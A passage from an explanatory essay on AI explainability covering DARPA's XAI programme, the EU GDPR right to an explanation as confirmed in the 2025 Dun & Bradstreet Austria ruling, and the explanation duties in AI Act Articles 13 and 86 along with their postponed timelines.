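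DARPA made user experiments central to the programme. In the first phase, each team was to compare users given full explanations with users given partial explanations or none, and with users of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. By the end, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest took part on their own, for instance through online marketplaces for small jobs.

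The organisers originally planned to test the teams on common problems in the second phase, but later decided they would learn more from a wide range of problems. As a result, the programme did not directly compare interpretable models with post-hoc explanations, although it had seemed to be structured for that comparison. The organisers also gave up on a computational model that would predict which explanations work, and settled for a descriptive one.

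The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and the managers expected AI systems to need the same flexibility. One group of researchers compared four combinations of explanations and found that some had important strengths but none was clearly best.

DARPA had started from the assumption, which Rudin disputes, that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate the supposed trade-off with a graph they call "notional", so its curve does not come from measurements. During the programme, researchers found some evidence against a strict trade-off. Training a system to produce explanations can give it extra guidance and improve its performance, though the managers did not expect this in every case. The finding gives developers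 a reason to consider explanation while building a model, but it does not show that people will be able to read the model, since an opaque network can learn to produce explanations too.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and applied from May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 also lets the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, so lawyers could dispute whether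 a right to an explanation existed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached its score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit. A Vienna court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her.

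That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply other scores it had calculated by the same rule, over the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and a company could not avoid the duty by saying its system was complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency had produced two conflicting assessments, it would also have to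 explain the difference.

The Court's reasoning concerns what the applicant learns, not how the model is built, so this standard matches neither explanation facilities nor interpretable models. A complete MYCIN-style trace could fail because it is too long, and an interpretable model could fail if the company merely sent the applicant its formula. A lender with a three-rule list could probably comply by showing the applicant which rule applied. A lender with an opaque network might also comply by stating, correctly, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 21,000. It is doubtful that the Shapley values from the earlier loan example would comply, because they do not show whether fixing one problem would have changed the decision. The Court did not discuss any of these methods.

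The words "actually applied" also make it risky to offer a plausible explanation that differs from what the system did, as REX could. Applicants usually lack the access they need to check for such a difference, a problem that the Court's approach to trade secrets partly addresses. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a business secret.

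However, the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it usually doesn't apply when a physician considers a program's advice and then makes their own decision. MYCIN's intended users worked this way, and so do many of the people XAI researchers hope to help.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

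Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions, including information that helps explain the output where applicable. Of these laws, Article 13 comes closest to requiring interpretability, because it concerns the design of the system. But a developer could try to meet the requirement with a separate explanation tool, and the information goes to the bank or hospital, not to the borrower or patient.

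Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so Article 86 can cover a loan officer's decision that relies on a score, which the GDPR may not. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

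The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation adopted in July 2026, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. One reason was a shortage of technical standards for companies to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

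Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to the uses in Annex III until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A borrower who relied on Article 86 in December 2026 would therefore have a right that formally applies but may not yet cover any lender's system.

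| Provision | Who receives the information | What they should receive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision | A concise explanation of the procedure and principles applied | In application; the Court confirmed the right in 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Output it can interpret, with instructions | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
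| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | In application since August 2026, perhaps without practical effect |

None of these provisions requires an interpretable model, but they may encourage companies to use one, since a lender with a short rule list can more easily show that its explanation is accurate. The provisions are not limited to learned models, so a lender that went back to handwritten rules could still owe its customers an explanation. The European Parliament and Council added a list of technologies that the bodies checking high-risk systems may be qualified to assess, and its first entry includes "expert and knowledge-based systems".

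### Explanations inside companies

Companies left to themselves seem to have been less concerned than the law with the people affected by models' decisions. For a 2020 paper, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organisations that used explanation methods and found that the main users of the explanations were engineers debugging their models, rather than the people affected.

These interviews are more direct evidence about practice than a count of papers, and they support the idea that the audience for explanations has moved towards developers. They are weaker evidence of a change over time, because MYCIN's explanation facility also began as a debugging tool and nobody conducted comparable interviews with companies in the 1980s. They also took place before the 2025 ruling, which may have led some companies to explain more to their customers. The recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues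 does not settle whether they have, because knowing which method someone uses does not show who reads the results.

Companies may also build explanations because their customers ask for them. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* describes a buyer who needs explanations to get a safety-critical product certified, and a radiologist who needs extra information to put a system's finding in context. The appropriate explanation depends on the reader. After a partly self-driving car hits a cyclist, engineers need a detailed record of the car's decisions, but before the crash the driver could have used a simple warning that the car had not recognised the cyclist. A manufacturer might need to provide both, and could do so without making the underlying model readable.

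Explanations also cost money, partly because they require creating and storing records of each decision. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* argues that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefit to society is greater than their cost. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits may reach a different conclusion. It benefits directly when an explanation helps an engineer find a fault, but when an explanation helps a rejected customer challenge a decision, the company bears the cost and may have to reveal how its product works.

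An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not properly justifying its refusal. The company provided nothing further, and more than five years later CK was still trying to enforce the decision. This single dispute may not be typical, but it shows that someone with a legal right to an explanation can wait years without getting one.

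### Why research revived around 2016

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* gives three reasons why research revived in 2016: developers of deep learning needed tools to explain their networks, the GDPR made explanation a legal and human rights issue, and industrial users realised that they needed explanations for safety-critical systems. It gives no data on how much each reason contributed. Dates help to test these reasons, but they can't prove causation on their own.

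The case for deep learning as the cause is the strongest. AlexNet succeeded in 2012, DARPA formulated its programme in 2015, and the agency's call named opaque machine learning as the problem it wanted to solve, so the funder stated its motive at the time. Opacity alone cannot explain the change, because researchers had known about it for decades. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* cites Gerald Peterson, who wrote in 1993 that people would not use neural networks in critical applications unless they could trust them, and that trust required understanding their inner workings. No boom in research followed, but by 2016 opaque models had become so useful that many organisations wanted to use them anyway.

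The revival of explainability research began before the GDPR was adopted in April 2016, so the law taking effect cannot have caused it. Researchers were already visualising the layers of deep networks and developing algorithms to learn rule lists, and DARPA was already planning its programme. When Nunes and Jannach ran their search that August, they also found several years of growth. Researchers could have anticipated the law, since the Commission had proposed it in 2012, but DARPA justified its programme by the needs of military users, not as a response to regulation.

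The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced already gave people a right to know the logic involved in certain automated decisions. It applied throughout the 2000s, when research on explanation was at its low point. The legal right was evidently not enough to sustain the field while the most successful systems needed little explaining or attracted little public concern.

The GDPR may have done more to spread interest in explanation after 2016. Jacovi found spurts of papers outside computer science in 2016 and 2018, the years the EU adopted the regulation and began to apply it. But DARPA issued its call for proposals in 2016 and was funding its teams in 2018, and deep learning was advancing throughout, so the timing fits all three influences. A better test would be to compare European research with research elsewhere, or to trace which papers cite the regulation as their reason for studying explanation.

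Demand from industry has the least evidence. Companies that make aircraft or medical equipment have good reasons to want explanations, but they had those reasons before 2016, and no one has shown that orders from them increased around that time.

It is easier to show that DARPA itself influenced research, though not by how much. The programme's managers believed it had stimulated work inside and outside the funded teams, but they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. DARPA was also following researchers, not only leading them, since it had spent a year surveying existing work before it issued the call. It probably did help to establish the field's name. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" to reflect its aim of making systems understandable through effective explanations, and its interest in the psychology of the people who receive them.

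These influences account better for the renewed interest in explanation than for any preference for interpretable models. Deep learning's success gave developers a reason to keep using models they could not interpret. DARPA gave the explanation interface as much weight as the model, and the GDPR required information that a person could understand. Researchers could respond to all three by building another explanation facility.
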